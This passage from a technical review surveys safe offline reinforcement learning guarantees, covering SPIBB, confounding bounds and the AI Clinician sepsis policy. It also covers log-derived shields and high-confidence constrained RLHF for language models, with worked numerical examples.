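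*Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any reference policy, not just the one that produced the log.

### Deep SPI: improvement during online training

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) studies a different setting, in which an agent keeps collecting data as its policy changes. The agent learns a compressed representation of the state and a world model that predicts rewards and next states. Compression adds another risk, because the network may merge two situations in which the current policy acts similarly, and a new policy may then take an action that is good in one and disastrous in the other.

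Their remedy is to limit each update. Every action's probability may change only by a factor between 2 − C and C, where C is between 1 and 2. For finite problems with exactly known values, they prove that such updates never lower the return and eventually reach the best policy. For large state spaces, they prove that the true improvement is at least the improvement predicted by the world model, minus

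ζ = H · (L_R/γ + K · L_P) · ( 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) )

H is the average episode length. L_R and L_P are the model's average errors in predicting rewards and next states under the current policy. K depends on how smoothly the model's predictions vary, and D is the largest factor by which the update raises any action's probability.

These average errors replace counts because an agent can estimate them even if no state ever repeats. However, the conditions are strict. D must be below 1/γ, so with γ = 0.99 an action with probability 20% can rise to at most about 20.2% in one update. With D = 1.005 and episodes of 100 steps, the formula multiplies the model error by about 30,000. An online agent can make many small updates and measure the errors again after each one, but a hospital with a fixed log could justify only the first update. Delgrange and colleagues also give a version with confidence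 bounds, but offline learning is not their focus.

The researchers tested the algorithm on 57 Atari games with added randomness. It had higher aggregate scores than both PPO, a widely used method that also discourages large updates, and DeepMDP, which learns a similar world model without limiting its effect on the policy. It also predicted transitions more accurately. The theorem does not strictly cover this algorithm, because the researchers used a PPO-style penalty instead of a hard limit on the ratios, which is difficult to enforce in a neural network. A variant that learned its policy entirely inside the world model is closer to the theorem, but its median score was lower than those of PPO and DeepMDP.

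### Theorems and certificates

A theorem about an algorithm applies to every log that meets its assumptions. If it contains unknown constants, it shows how the loss shrinks with more data but gives no number for a particular policy. Someone deciding whether to deploy a policy needs a certificate, which is a number computed from held-out data, such as a lower bound of 0.63 on the policy's return.

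| Method | Theorem | Number available to a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Returns a bad policy with probability at most δ | Lower bound on the candidate's return |
| Tabular SPIBB | Loss at most ζ, with explicit constants | ζ, usually too large to be useful |
| SPIBB-DQN | None for neural networks | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Loss shrinks with n, constants hidden | None |
| ATAC | Loss shrinks with N, constants hidden | None |
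| Deep SPI | Loss limited by model error | Model error on fresh data, with a very large multiplier |

Liu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no offline learning algorithm gave a sharp confidence interval for its policy's performance. A deployer can still get a certificate by training any of these methods on the search set and applying the 2015 test to the resulting policy. In the two-drug example, certifying the 36% policy takes about 1,150 test patients under a normal bound on the difference in returns. "Always B" takes the same number, because a smaller change to the behavior policy reduces the gain and the noise by the same proportion.

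However, the test fails for policies that choose one exact value on a continuous scale, such as a dose of 4.137 mg. The chance that a clinician gave exactly that dose is practically zero, so every importance weight is zero.

### How closely current methods follow the data

Many offline methods rely on staying near the logged actions instead of on a certificate. One of them, TD3+BC, trains a deterministic policy to maximize the critic's estimate minus a penalty for the squared distance from the logged action. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, varied the weight on the critic, T, from 0.05 to 40 in nine D4RL walking and running tasks, with four runs per setting.

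| Weight on the critic | TD3+BC, mean score | Four-step version, mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| 2.5 to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| 12 to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

TD3+BC did best at T = 1.5. Above T = 10, its mean score was below 20 in two thirds of the combinations of task and setting. The four-step version trains four policies in sequence, with the first tied to the log and each later one tied to the policy before it. It performed well over a wider range of settings, but it also got worse when T was large.

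Choi and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement from such a chain, but the bound subtracts twice the critic's error, and they do not assume that this error is small in a trained network. They identified the ranges in the table after seeing the scores. When they chose T using two of the three simulated robots, the results on the third were mixed.

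## What changes when the logged decisions were made by people

The guarantees so far assume that the analyst knows how likely each logged action was, that one policy chose all the actions, and that the log contains everything that influenced the choices. They also assume that the environment stays the same and that the records are accurate. Software that draws its actions from stored probabilities satisfies the first three assumptions by design, but a group of clinicians usually doesn't, and each violation affects the guarantees differently.

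### Unknown action probabilities

Clinicians record which drug they prescribed, but not how likely they were to prescribe each drug. The analyst has to estimate these probabilities, most simply as the share of patients in the same state who received each drug. Estimating them causes no problem in the two-drug example, because it gives the same value for "always B" as weighted importance sampling.

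With many states, the analyst needs a model to predict the clinicians' choices, and errors in its predictions make the weights wrong. Suppose B is the worse drug, with a success rate of 0.50 against 0.60 for A, so the clinicians' return is 0.58. If the model estimates the probability of B as 0.16 when it is actually 0.20, the expected estimate for "always B" is 0.2 × 0.50/0.16 = 0.625, and a large enough log will certify the worse drug. Dividing by the sum of the weights corrects the error if it is the same for every patient, but not if it varies between patients.

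SPIBB has a similar problem because it copies the baseline's probabilities for rare actions. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes give the algorithm an estimated baseline, π̂_b, made of the observed frequencies. They split the new policy's improvement over the true baseline into two parts:

J(π) − J(π_b) = [ J(π) − J(π̂_b) ] + [ J(π̂_b) − J(π_b) ]

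The first part compares the new policy with the estimated baseline, and the original guarantee limits how negative it can be. The second is the difference between the estimated baseline and the people it imitates. If the original algorithm guarantees a loss of at most ζ with probability 1 − δ, the version with an estimated baseline guarantees a loss of at most

ζ + (2R_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2N) )

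with probability 1 − δ − 2δ′. R_max is the largest possible reward, N is the number of trajectories, and δ′ is the failure probability that the user allows for estimating the baseline.

No setting of the algorithm reduces the extra term. Simão and colleagues explain that if a setting could, a user could take an empty log, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect the algorithm to return a policy at least as good. The term depends on the number of trajectories because the steps within a trajectory depend on each other, so a few very long trajectories provide little information about how people usually behave.

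Like the other constants in this literature, this one is very conservative. In the problem with 25 states and 4 actions, with δ′ = 0.025, the extra term takes about 25 million trajectories to fall to 0.1. For the two drugs and 2,000 patients it is 0.144, although the estimated baseline's return typically differs from the true baseline's by less than 0.001. The proof also has a loose step. It applies the SPIBB guarantee to the estimated baseline because that policy could have produced the log, but the guarantee concerns a policy that existed before the log did.

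In their experiments, Simão and colleagues generated 1,000 logs of each size from a simulated helicopter and measured how often the learned policy beat the true baseline's average return.

| Baseline given to the algorithm | SPIBB, 3,000 steps | Soft-SPIBB, 3,000 steps | SPIBB, 10,000 steps | Soft-SPIBB, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 93% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Neural network estimate | 58% | 76% | 97% | 100% |
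| Pseudo-count estimate | 51% | 79% | 93% | 98% |

Estimating the baseline reduces performance only slightly with 10,000 steps, but with 3,000 steps, SPIBB with an estimated baseline fails to improve in more than 40% of runs. The baseline was a single piece of software, so these results don't cover the other ways people differ from it.

### A baseline that no one follows

Suppose ten clinicians produced the log. Eight always prescribe A and two always prescribe B. If patients see a clinician at random, 20% of them receive B, as before. The estimated baseline is "A with probability 0.8, B with probability 0.2", but none of the ten clinicians prescribes that way.

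The guarantee then applies to the group's average return. A policy that gives B to half of the patients has a return of 0.65, which is better than the group's 0.62 but worse than the 0.70 of the two clinicians who always prescribe B. Those clinicians' patients would do worse under the new policy.

The importance weights are still correct when each patient has one visit, but they are badly wrong when each has five. The estimated baseline gives patients who received B every time a weight of 3,125, which would be right if clinicians chose independently at each visit, but these patients make up a fifth of this log. The expected estimate for "always B" is therefore 0.2 × 3,125 × 0.70, or about 438, even though the return cannot exceed 1.

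The remedy is to record which clinician treated each patient. Each patient had a 20% chance of seeing a clinician who prescribes B, so the correct weight for the whole course of treatment is 5. A normal-approximation bound then requires about 920 test patients, compared with about 700,000 when every clinician varies the drug from visit to visit. Consistent disagreement between clinicians is therefore useful, as long as their patients are comparable.

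### Hidden confounding

A confounder is something that affects both the choice of action and the outcome. If the log records it, the analyst can compare patients who are alike in that respect. Collecting more of the same data won't remove the bias from an unrecorded confounder.

Suppose half the patients are mildly ill and half severely ill, and the log doesn't record which. Drug A succeeds for 80% of mild patients and 40% of severe ones. Drug B's success rate is 5 percentage points lower in each group. The clinicians can see how ill each patient is, and they give B to 36% of mild patients and 4% of severe ones.

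| | Success rate in the log | True success rate if everyone received it |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Drug B | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Clinicians' mixture | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Patients given B do well in the log because nine out of ten of them were mildly ill to begin with. B went to 20% of patients, so an analyst without the severity data gives each of them a weight of 5 and estimates the return of "always B" as 0.71. With a floor of 0.59, δ = 0.05 and 2,000 test patients, a normal bound approves "always B" in about 92% of logs. The policy is worse than the baseline, so the failure probability is about 92% instead of the allowed 5%. It approaches 100% as the log grows, because the estimate concentrates around 0.71 rather than the policy's true return.

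The bias can also make treatment look worse than it is. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) describes doctors who treat the sickest patients most aggressively. These patients die more often despite the treatment, so an evaluation that ignores severity may rank never treating anyone as the best policy.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, recount a well-known case in which an observational study found 40–50% less coronary heart disease among women who took hormone replacement therapy. A parallel clinical trial had to stop its hormone arm early because heart disease was dangerously more frequent in that group. Prescriptions later fell by 80%.

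Hidden information also undermines the usual fallback of copying the baseline. Suppose that B instead raises the success rate of mild patients by 5 points and lowers that of severe patients by 20. The clinicians mostly avoid giving B to severe patients, so their return is 0.605. A program that copies their observed frequencies gives B to a random 20% of all patients, and its return is 0.585. SPIBB would copy the baseline in this way wherever data are scarce. An algorithm that returns NSF leaves the clinicians in charge, so the return stays at 0.605.

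### A bound on how much the log can mislead

Since the log cannot reveal the size of a hidden bias, Kallus and Zhou ask the user to assume a limit on it. Let ẽ be the probability of a treatment given what the log records. Let e be the true probability, which may also depend on the outcome that the patient would have on that treatment. The sensitivity parameter Γ (gamma, at least 1) limits the ratio of their odds:

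1/Γ ≤ [ e / (1 − e) ] / [ ẽ / (1 − ẽ) ] ≤ Γ

Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding, and an infinite Γ means no restriction. In the severity example, 80% of all patients received A, which is odds of 4 to 1. Patients for whom A would fail are mostly severely ill, so a larger share of them, 88%, received A, which is odds of 7.3 to 1. The ratio of these odds is 1.83. It is smaller for the other combinations of drug and outcome, so any Γ of at least 1.83 is large enough for this log.

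A limit on the odds implies a range for each patient's weight. If the ordinary weight is w̃, the true weight lies between 1 + (w̃ − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(w̃ − 1). For a B patient, Γ = 1.5 gives a range from 3.7 to 7. Within these ranges, the method picks the weights that make the new policy look worst compared with the baseline. For "always B", it gives low weights to successes on B and high weights to failures on B, and does the opposite for A. It searches for the policy whose worst-case improvement is largest, much as Petrik and colleagues do with plausible environments.

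The table shows the worst-case improvement of "always B" in two very large logs. The first is the log with hidden severity. The second is the original example, in which clinicians choose at random and B really is better.

| Γ | Hidden severity (true change −0.04) | Random choice (true change +0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.12 | +0.08 |
| 1.1 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| 1.25 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
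| 2 | −0.14 | −0.18 |

The method rejects the harmful policy only when Γ exceeds about 1.39, but it rejects the good one from about 1.25. No single value gets both logs right, because the misleading log gives the stronger apparent evidence for B. More data would narrow the confidence interval but not the range that Γ allows, so the hospital could reject the better drug forever.

Kallus and Zhou prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's true loss relative to the baseline exceeds the worst-case loss calculated from the data by at most a term that shrinks like 1/√n. If the baseline is among the policies considered, the calculated worst-case loss is at most zero, so the learned policy is no worse than the baseline up to that term. This holds as long as the true weights lie within the allowed ranges and every patient had some minimum chance of receiving each treatment.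 The baseline must be a rule that uses only logged information, such as "always A", so the theorem doesn't cover comparisons with clinicians who act on what they see at the bedside.

Assuming the worst for every patient at once can be too pessimistic if only a few patients have unusual hidden risks. Kallus and Zhou therefore offer a version that also limits the average deviation of the weights. In a partly simulated study based on the hormone therapy data, their method could improve on the baseline under realistic confounding, while methods that ignored the confounding caused harm.

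Choosing Γ is the harder problem. One approach is to leave out a variable that the log does record, such as age, measure how much this changes the estimated odds of treatment, and judge whether an unrecorded variable could plausibly change them as much. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives exact formulas for the worst case under the same model but still describes the choice of Γ as unresolved.

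The meaning of Γ also depends on how the odds limit is defined. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the limit to sequences of decisions and lets the true probability depend on the hidden variable instead of the outcome. Severe patients receive B with odds of 1 to 24, compared with 1 to 4 overall, so the same log requires Γ = 6 under this definition.

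### Change over time

An estimate from a log describes the period the log covers. Suppose that over five years the success rate of B falls steadily from 0.80 to 0.60, perhaps because of drug resistance, while A stays at 0.60. B's average over the log is 0.70, so "always B" looks as good as it did in the original example. If the trend continues, B will succeed in 58% of patients next year, compared with 59.6% for the clinicians' mixture.

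The change from one month to the next is only a third of a percentage point, so it is easy to miss. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) argues that assuming a constant environment can be harmful even when change is slow, contrary to common belief. Its experiments suggest that algorithms that ignore change can be more likely to deploy unsafe policies when the change is slow. The paper's algorithm provides a safety guarantee if performance follows a smooth trend.

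A simple way to use such a trend is to fit a straight line to the weighted returns and extend it to next year. In this example the forecast would be correct on average, but it would require about 5.3 times as many patients for the same margin of error. Using only the final year of data requires about as many, since it discards four fifths of the log, and it still gives 0.62 for B, which is too high. Neither approach helps if a new bacterial strain arrives next month, because the log contains no sign of it.

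People also change how they decide over time. Suppose the two drugs are equally good, but better nursing raises the success rate from 0.50 in the first half of the log to 0.70 in the second. Clinicians also increase their use of B from 10% in the first half to 30% in the second. In the pooled log, B succeeds in 65% of patients and the baseline in 60%, so B appears to help. Here the log records the confounder, which is the date, so estimating the action probabilities separately for each period removes the bias.

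Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that analysts can mistake changes in practice for a treatment effect. Zhao recommends testing on a later period or a different hospital, since a random split of the log hides such changes. The 2015 test allows a random split, which is valid if the environment is constant, but the test does not detect when it isn't.

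### Corrupted records

The held-out test assumes that the logged records are accurate. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) modelled an attacker who alters the training data in the most damaging way, and found that a couple of existing methods are extremely sensitive to even a few corrupted records. ("Seldonian" algorithms let the user specify unwanted behaviour and a limit on its probability.) The confidence level does not protect against false records, because it accounts only for chance in which patients enter the log.

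The test is sensitive to corrupted data because a few trajectories can carry much of the total importance weight, and an error in one of them can then change the result. Ozisik and Thomas propose a more robust algorithm, but its user must supply an upper limit on the number of corrupted records. The sensitivity matters even without an attacker, because people who enter data by hand make mistakes.

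### The sepsis policy

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Intensive care doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels), but disagree about the doses. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used the records of 17,083 admissions at one hospital to learn a dosing policy called the AI Clinician. They grouped the patients' measurements into 750 states and divided time into four-hour steps. Five dose levels for each treatment gave 25 possible actions. The reward was 100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 otherwise.

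They built 500 versions of the policy and estimated the return of each on held-out patients, using weighted importance sampling and the bootstrap. They chose the version with the highest 95% lower bound, which was above the 95% upper bound for the clinicians' policy. On a second database of 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units, the median estimated return was 84.5 for the chosen policy and 56.9 for the clinicians.

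Picking the best of 500 lower bounds brings back the multiple comparisons problem, so the 95% confidence level doesn't apply to the chosen policy's bound. Testing on the second database largely solves this, because the researchers had already chosen the policy, but it doesn't address unknown action probabilities or hidden confounding.

Long horizons are another problem. Clinicians in the second database gave close to the recommended dose of vasopressor 58% of the time and of fluid 36% of the time. If these matches were independent across the two drugs and over time, only about seven of the 79,073 patients would have received both recommended doses throughout their first 24 hours. The true number is probably higher, since many patients need no vasopressor for long periods. Even so, the estimate for a policy that runs for three days depends on a small part of the log.

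The same evaluation methods have also estimated a high return, relative to current practice, for a "zero-drug" policy that never gives either treatment. Ji and colleagues cite this as a sign of confounding, since doctors give the drugs to the sickest patients. Because these methods rate withholding all treatment highly, their high estimates for other policies are weak evidence that those policies are better.

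Jeter and colleagues questioned the policy in 2019, and Komorowski, Celi and colleagues responded with further details of their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). Ji and colleagues then rebuilt the policy from the published code, using 20,090 admissions from the first hospital's database. They looked for states where the policy was surprisingly aggressive or successful, used the model to simulate what would happen to the patients, and compared the simulations with the patients' medical records.

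One patient was recovering well from heart surgery and no longer needed support, but the policy would have restarted large doses of both fluid and vasopressor. The log contained 632 visits to her state. Clinicians had chosen the recommended action in six of them, and all six patients survived. After the most common action, a little fluid and no vasopressor, 148 patients survived and 13 died. The model therefore estimated that the rare treatment was better. Even if both treatments had the same 92% survival rate, all six patients would survive 60% of the time.

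The original method discarded actions seen fewer than five times in a state, so it allowed this action, which had been seen six times. SPIBB with N∧ = 10 would have kept the clinicians' probability for it. The problem was widespread. In the 100 states where clinicians most rarely took the recommended action, that action appeared 6.4 times on average, compared with 154.5 for the most common one. These states made up 26% of the logged steps. Clinicians usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of them, while the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87.

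Another patient had advanced lung cancer and died after he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment. The model predicted that he would survive in every simulation. Its inputs included his vital signs and laboratory results but not his diagnosis, which influenced both his treatment and his death.

The researchers introduced further errors when they cut long stays off after 20 steps and recorded the patient's eventual survival or death as if it had followed immediately. This made the model overestimate how often stays end at earlier steps. Among stays that ended in discharge and survival, the patient was still on vasopressors at the end of 4.9% of the logged stays and 52.8% of those simulated under the learned policy. No confidence bound on the model's own predictions would reveal this, because the fault is in the data, which the model assumes to be correct.

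Ji and colleagues note that individual cases don't prove the model is fundamentally wrong. Their aggregate figures are stronger evidence, but they concern how the policy was built and don't establish whether patients would do better or worse under it.

### Prospective tests

Answering that question requires a study in which the policy influences care. The Health Research Authority's summary of *AI Clinician XP1* describes a first stage in two NHS trusts (groups of British public hospitals), where the software ran in "shadow mode", with its recommendations hidden from the doctors on duty. In a second stage, the doctors would see them. According to Veeva's registry entry for *AI Clinician XP2*, the next study would run the software in real time on bedside computers in four intensive care units. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision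 support system* is a protocol for an observational study in four units, intended to confirm that the software is robust and technically reliable. Such a study can reveal crashes or absurd advice, but without a comparison group it cannot show whether the policy saves lives.

Zhao's September 2026 review still describes prospective evaluations as scarce and finds that most of the literature develops policies from past records. He adds that showing a recommendation to a clinician changes the policy being tested, since the clinician may accept, modify, delay or ignore it. In the hidden-severity example, suppose the software recommends B for everyone and the clinicians follow it only for mild patients. The return is then 0.575, compared with 0.55 for the recommended policy and 0.59 for the old practice, so certifying "always B" would not certify the policy the clinicians carry out.

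Randomized trials are possible for narrower questions. *Development to implementation to evaluation* describes PRECISE, a trial of intravenous fluids for sepsis in several hospitals. An algorithm uses vital signs to identify a group of patients who, in earlier analyses, seemed to do better with balanced fluids than with saline. The trial randomly assigns these patients to usual care or to an alert that prompts the clinician to switch to balanced fluids. The assignment probabilities are therefore known, and unmeasured severity of illness cannot influence the assignment. However, PRECISE does not use reinforcement learning, and it tests one switch between two fluids instead of a sequence of doses.

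## Harm defined by unsafe states or by a learned cost model

To limit harm separately from return, an analyst needs data that records harm. Without such data, the analyst can list unsafe states, such as cardiac arrest, or train a model on human judgements to score how harmful an outcome is. Researchers have built high-confidence guarantees on both. These guarantees apply to the listed states or the score, so their value depends on how accurately the list or score represents harm.

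### A shield computed from the log

A shield removes dangerous actions before a learning algorithm chooses among the rest. Shields are common for agents that learn by trial and error, but computing one normally requires a known model of the risks in the environment. Galesloot and colleagues compute a shield from the log and combine it with SPIBB, so they no longer have to assume the baseline is safe.

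The method needs the log, a set of unsafe states, a set of target states (such as discharge from hospital) and a graph of the environment, which lists the states that can follow each state and action. The method has four steps.

1. Estimate the probability of every transition in the graph, and put a margin η on each side of the estimate:

   η = √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N(s, a)) )

The intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality, with δ_T equal to δ divided by the number of transitions in the graph. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals are then correct simultaneously.

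2. Give target states the value 1 and unsafe states the value 0. For every other state, find the lowest average value of the next state that the intervals allow under each action, and give the state the value of its best action. Repeat until nothing changes. The result, Q(s, a), is the worst-case chance of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state, if the agent takes action a now and the safest actions afterwards.

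3. Remove every action for which Q(s, a) is 1 − θ or less, where θ is the permitted risk.

4. Share out the baseline's probability on the removed actions equally among the remaining ones. Run SPIBB with this "shielded baseline" in place of the original.

In the two-drug example, let severe harm be the unsafe state and finishing treatment without it the target. Suppose 8 of the 8,000 logged patients on A and 20 of the 2,000 on B suffered severe harm. The graph has four transitions, so with δ = 0.1 the margin is 0.017 for A and 0.033 for B. Adding these margins to the observed rates gives a worst-case risk of 1.8% for A and 4.3% for B. With θ = 0.03, the shield removes B and everyone receives A. With θ = 0.05, it removes neither drug, and SPIBB with a low enough N∧ gives everyone B.

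Because θ is an absolute limit, the method does not compare the new policy's risk with the baseline's. A hospital could set θ to the clinicians' rate of severe harm, 0.0028, but the method would then need about 680,000 patients on A to show that even A is below that limit. Galesloot and colleagues chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity and note that other methods may give tighter intervals.

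Removing B also means that SPIBB guarantees improvement relative to the shielded baseline, which has a return of 0.60, so the learned policy's return may be below the clinicians' 0.62. However, severe harms fall from 28 to 10 per 10,000 patients.

### Risk that the shield doesn't count

Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action the shield keeps leaves a true chance of at least 1 − θ of reaching a target safely. That chance assumes the agent takes the safest actions from then on, but SPIBB picks later actions for their return. To keep the computation tractable, the shield also ignores the risk the agent has already taken. Some earlier shields instead enforce the limit from the start of the episode.

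The difference matters when patients return. Suppose each patient makes five visits, the risk of severe harm per visit is 0.001 on A and 0.01 on B, and the analyst knows both values exactly. Giving B at the first visit and A at the other four carries a total risk of 1.4%. With θ = 0.015, the shield allows B at the first visit, and the same calculation allows it at every later visit. A policy that always prescribes B therefore passes the shield every time, yet 4.9% of its patients suffer severe harm, more than three times θ.

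The guarantee also depends on the graph. If nobody has linked a drug to a certain side effect, the graph has no transition from the drug to that effect, and the method gives it a probability of zero no matter how much data is available.

The proof also assumes that every state has at least one action that satisfies θ. In practice some states have none, and the guarantee doesn't cover them. In those states, the algorithm keeps the action closest to the limit, along with any others whose worst-case chance is within a margin κ of it. A smaller problem is that the stated confidence isn't exact when data are few, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequency of a transition, but the method centres its intervals on an estimate that a Bayesian prior pulls toward equal probabilities.

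### Four simulated tests of the shield

Galesloot and colleagues tested shielded and ordinary SPIBB on four simulated problems, with δ = 0.1 and 1,000 runs per setting. Each baseline mixed a sensible policy with random choice, and the algorithms had to estimate it from the log.

| Problem | States | Actions | What the agent must avoid | N∧ | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated environments | 50 | 4 | Five trap states | 3 | 0.2 |
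| Wet Chicken (a boat near a waterfall) | 26 | 5 | Going over the edge | 7 | 0.2 |
| Frozen Lake (a slippery grid) | 64 | 4 | Holes in the ice | 3 | 0.2 |
| Simplified Pacman | 117,649 | 4 | Two ghosts | 3 | 0.01 |

The shielded version generally had a higher return with small logs, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs, and the two versions performed about equally with large logs. The gap was widest in Pacman, where the shielded version's worst 1% of runs did better than the ordinary version's average at every log size. In Frozen Lake, the shielded version almost never had a negative return, though with little data it learned to avoid the holes without ever reaching the goal. The researchers got a similar pattern when they added the shield to DUIPI, which lowers an action's value in proportion to its estimated uncertainty.

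Part of this advantage probably comes from the graph. The randomly generated environments have up to 800 transitions, so the margin is above 1 for any action seen fewer than five times and falls to 0.1 only after about 480 observations. With small logs, most intervals therefore run from almost 0 to 1. The shield can then distinguish actions mainly by where they could lead, information that the user supplied and ordinary SPIBB doesn't use.

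The experiments are also weaker evidence about safety than about return. Galesloot and colleagues did not report how often each policy entered an unsafe state. They inferred safety from the return, since every unsafe state carried a negative reward. A shield would matter most when the reward leaves out severe harm, as in the two-drug example, but none of the four problems has such a reward.

More data made the shielded baseline worse in some problems. As the intervals narrow, more actions fall within a fixed θ, including risky ones that the wide intervals had excluded. Someone who tunes θ on a small log would have to tune it again as the log grows.

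### Limiting the harm score of a language model

Nobody can list all the harmful texts that a language model might write. Developers usually adjust language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the language model then trains to write replies with high predicted reward. The prompt is the state and the whole reply is the action, so each episode has one decision. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps the model near a reference model, usually the version from before this stage.

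A single reward model has to trade helpfulness against harm. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, collects separate judgements of the two and uses them to train a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm. It then maximizes the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost, E[C] ≤ τ. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that the limit applies to the average because keeping the cost of every possible reply below it is too hard with neural networks.

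Safe RLHF gives no assurance that the trained model meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds one with a method called HC-RLHF, which applies the Seldonian framework to Safe RLHF. As in the 2015 algorithm, the first step is to find a candidate, here under a deliberately strict constraint:

mean cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ, with K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n

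Here t is the matching quantile of Student's t distribution, B is the number of replies in a training batch, and n is the number of test prompts. With B = 32 and n = 4,000, K is about 0.97, whereas the test adds a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations. Training therefore uses a much larger margin than the test, which compensates for the search's repeated use of the same training prompts.

The candidate then answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the replies, and the algorithm returns NSF unless the upper bound on the mean score is at or below τ. This test needs no importance weights, because the candidate writes its own replies and the cost model can score any reply immediately. A hospital can't test a candidate policy on patients this way. Certification here doesn't need the large samples required in the earlier sections, but only because the learned model's scores replace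 measured outcomes.

### How HC-RLHF performed

The researchers trained three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B, with δ = 0.1. To check the guarantee, they ran the full procedure 30 times on the smallest model, using resampled sets of 1,000 prompts and τ = 0. No run returned a model whose mean cost on a large held-out set exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, this would happen in only 4% of such experiments, assuming the runs are independent. However, every candidate passed the safety test, so the result is evidence that the strict training works but doesn't show whether the test catches bad candidates.

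In a second experiment, they lowered τ in steps from 0 to −12 and trained Llama3.2-3B once for each value, on 72,000 samples. Safe RLHF met the limit down to −7 and missed it at −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met it at every value.

They also asked an OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare replies to 100 randomly chosen test prompts.

| Model | Criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
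| Llama3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |

With so few prompts, a harmlessness lead of 46 to 29 is only borderline evidence. The comparison also favours HC-RLHF because its strict constraint amounts to training with a lower τ. Safe RLHF with a lower τ might have closed some of the gap.

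### What zero means on the cost scale

The threshold τ is an absolute number, but the scale it refers to has no natural zero. HC-RLHF trains its cost model with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people judge reply y more harmful than reply y′ is

σ( C(x, y) − C(x, y′) )

where σ is the logistic function and x is the prompt. Only the difference matters. Adding 50 to the score of every reply to one prompt would fit the judgements equally well, so the preference data cannot determine whether a mean of 0 is good or bad. Safe RLHF adds terms that push the scores of harmful replies above zero and those of harmless ones below it. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out.

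*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, found that the mean cost of its reference model was about 0 and therefore set τ = −10 for its Safe RLHF comparison. If the reference model in the HC-RLHF experiments also had a mean cost of about 0, τ = 0 would have meant roughly that the trained model was no more harmful on average than the reference model.

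The test could compare the two models directly by having both answer the same prompts and bounding the mean difference in cost. Any constant added to all the scores for a prompt would cancel in the difference. This would give an SPI-style guarantee on harm instead of return.

The starting model also matters when the algorithm returns NSF, because the developer may then go back to it. In the 2026 experiments, the cost model rated only 55% of the reference model's replies as safe.

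### Beyond the average cost

A limit on the mean lets many mild replies offset a few bad ones. If 90% of replies score −10 and the other 10% score +20, the mean is −7, which would meet a limit of τ = −4 even though one reply in ten is harmful.

Chittepu and colleagues constrain the whole distribution of costs relative to the reference model. In their method, RAD, the ideal is that the new model's cost is no higher than the reference model's at every quantile, which means its median reply, its worst 1% of replies and so on. They implement this by adding up the gaps at the quantiles where the new model has the lower cost, and requiring the total to be at least κ, which they set to 10. (This κ is unrelated to the one in the shield.)

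The constraint falls short of the ideal because it ignores quantiles where the new model is worse. A model whose costs are 20 points lower over the best 90% of replies has a total of 18 and satisfies the constraint, even if costs for its worst 10% are 50 points higher than before. Chittepu and colleagues report that such reversals typically shrink toward zero during training. They also offer variants that give more weight to the replies with the highest costs. RAD has no held-out test and no confidence level.

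On the test prompts, the cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's replies as safe. The figure ranged from 88% to 97% across the versions of RAD, and the best version counts only the highest-cost replies.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the base model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text.

### Errors in the cost model

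All of these methods rely on the learned cost. HC-RLHF uses the same cost model in training and in the test. Testing on held-out prompts protects against a candidate that happens to do well on the training prompts, but if the cost model underrates some kind of harmful reply, training will favour such replies and the test will pass them, whatever the confidence level.

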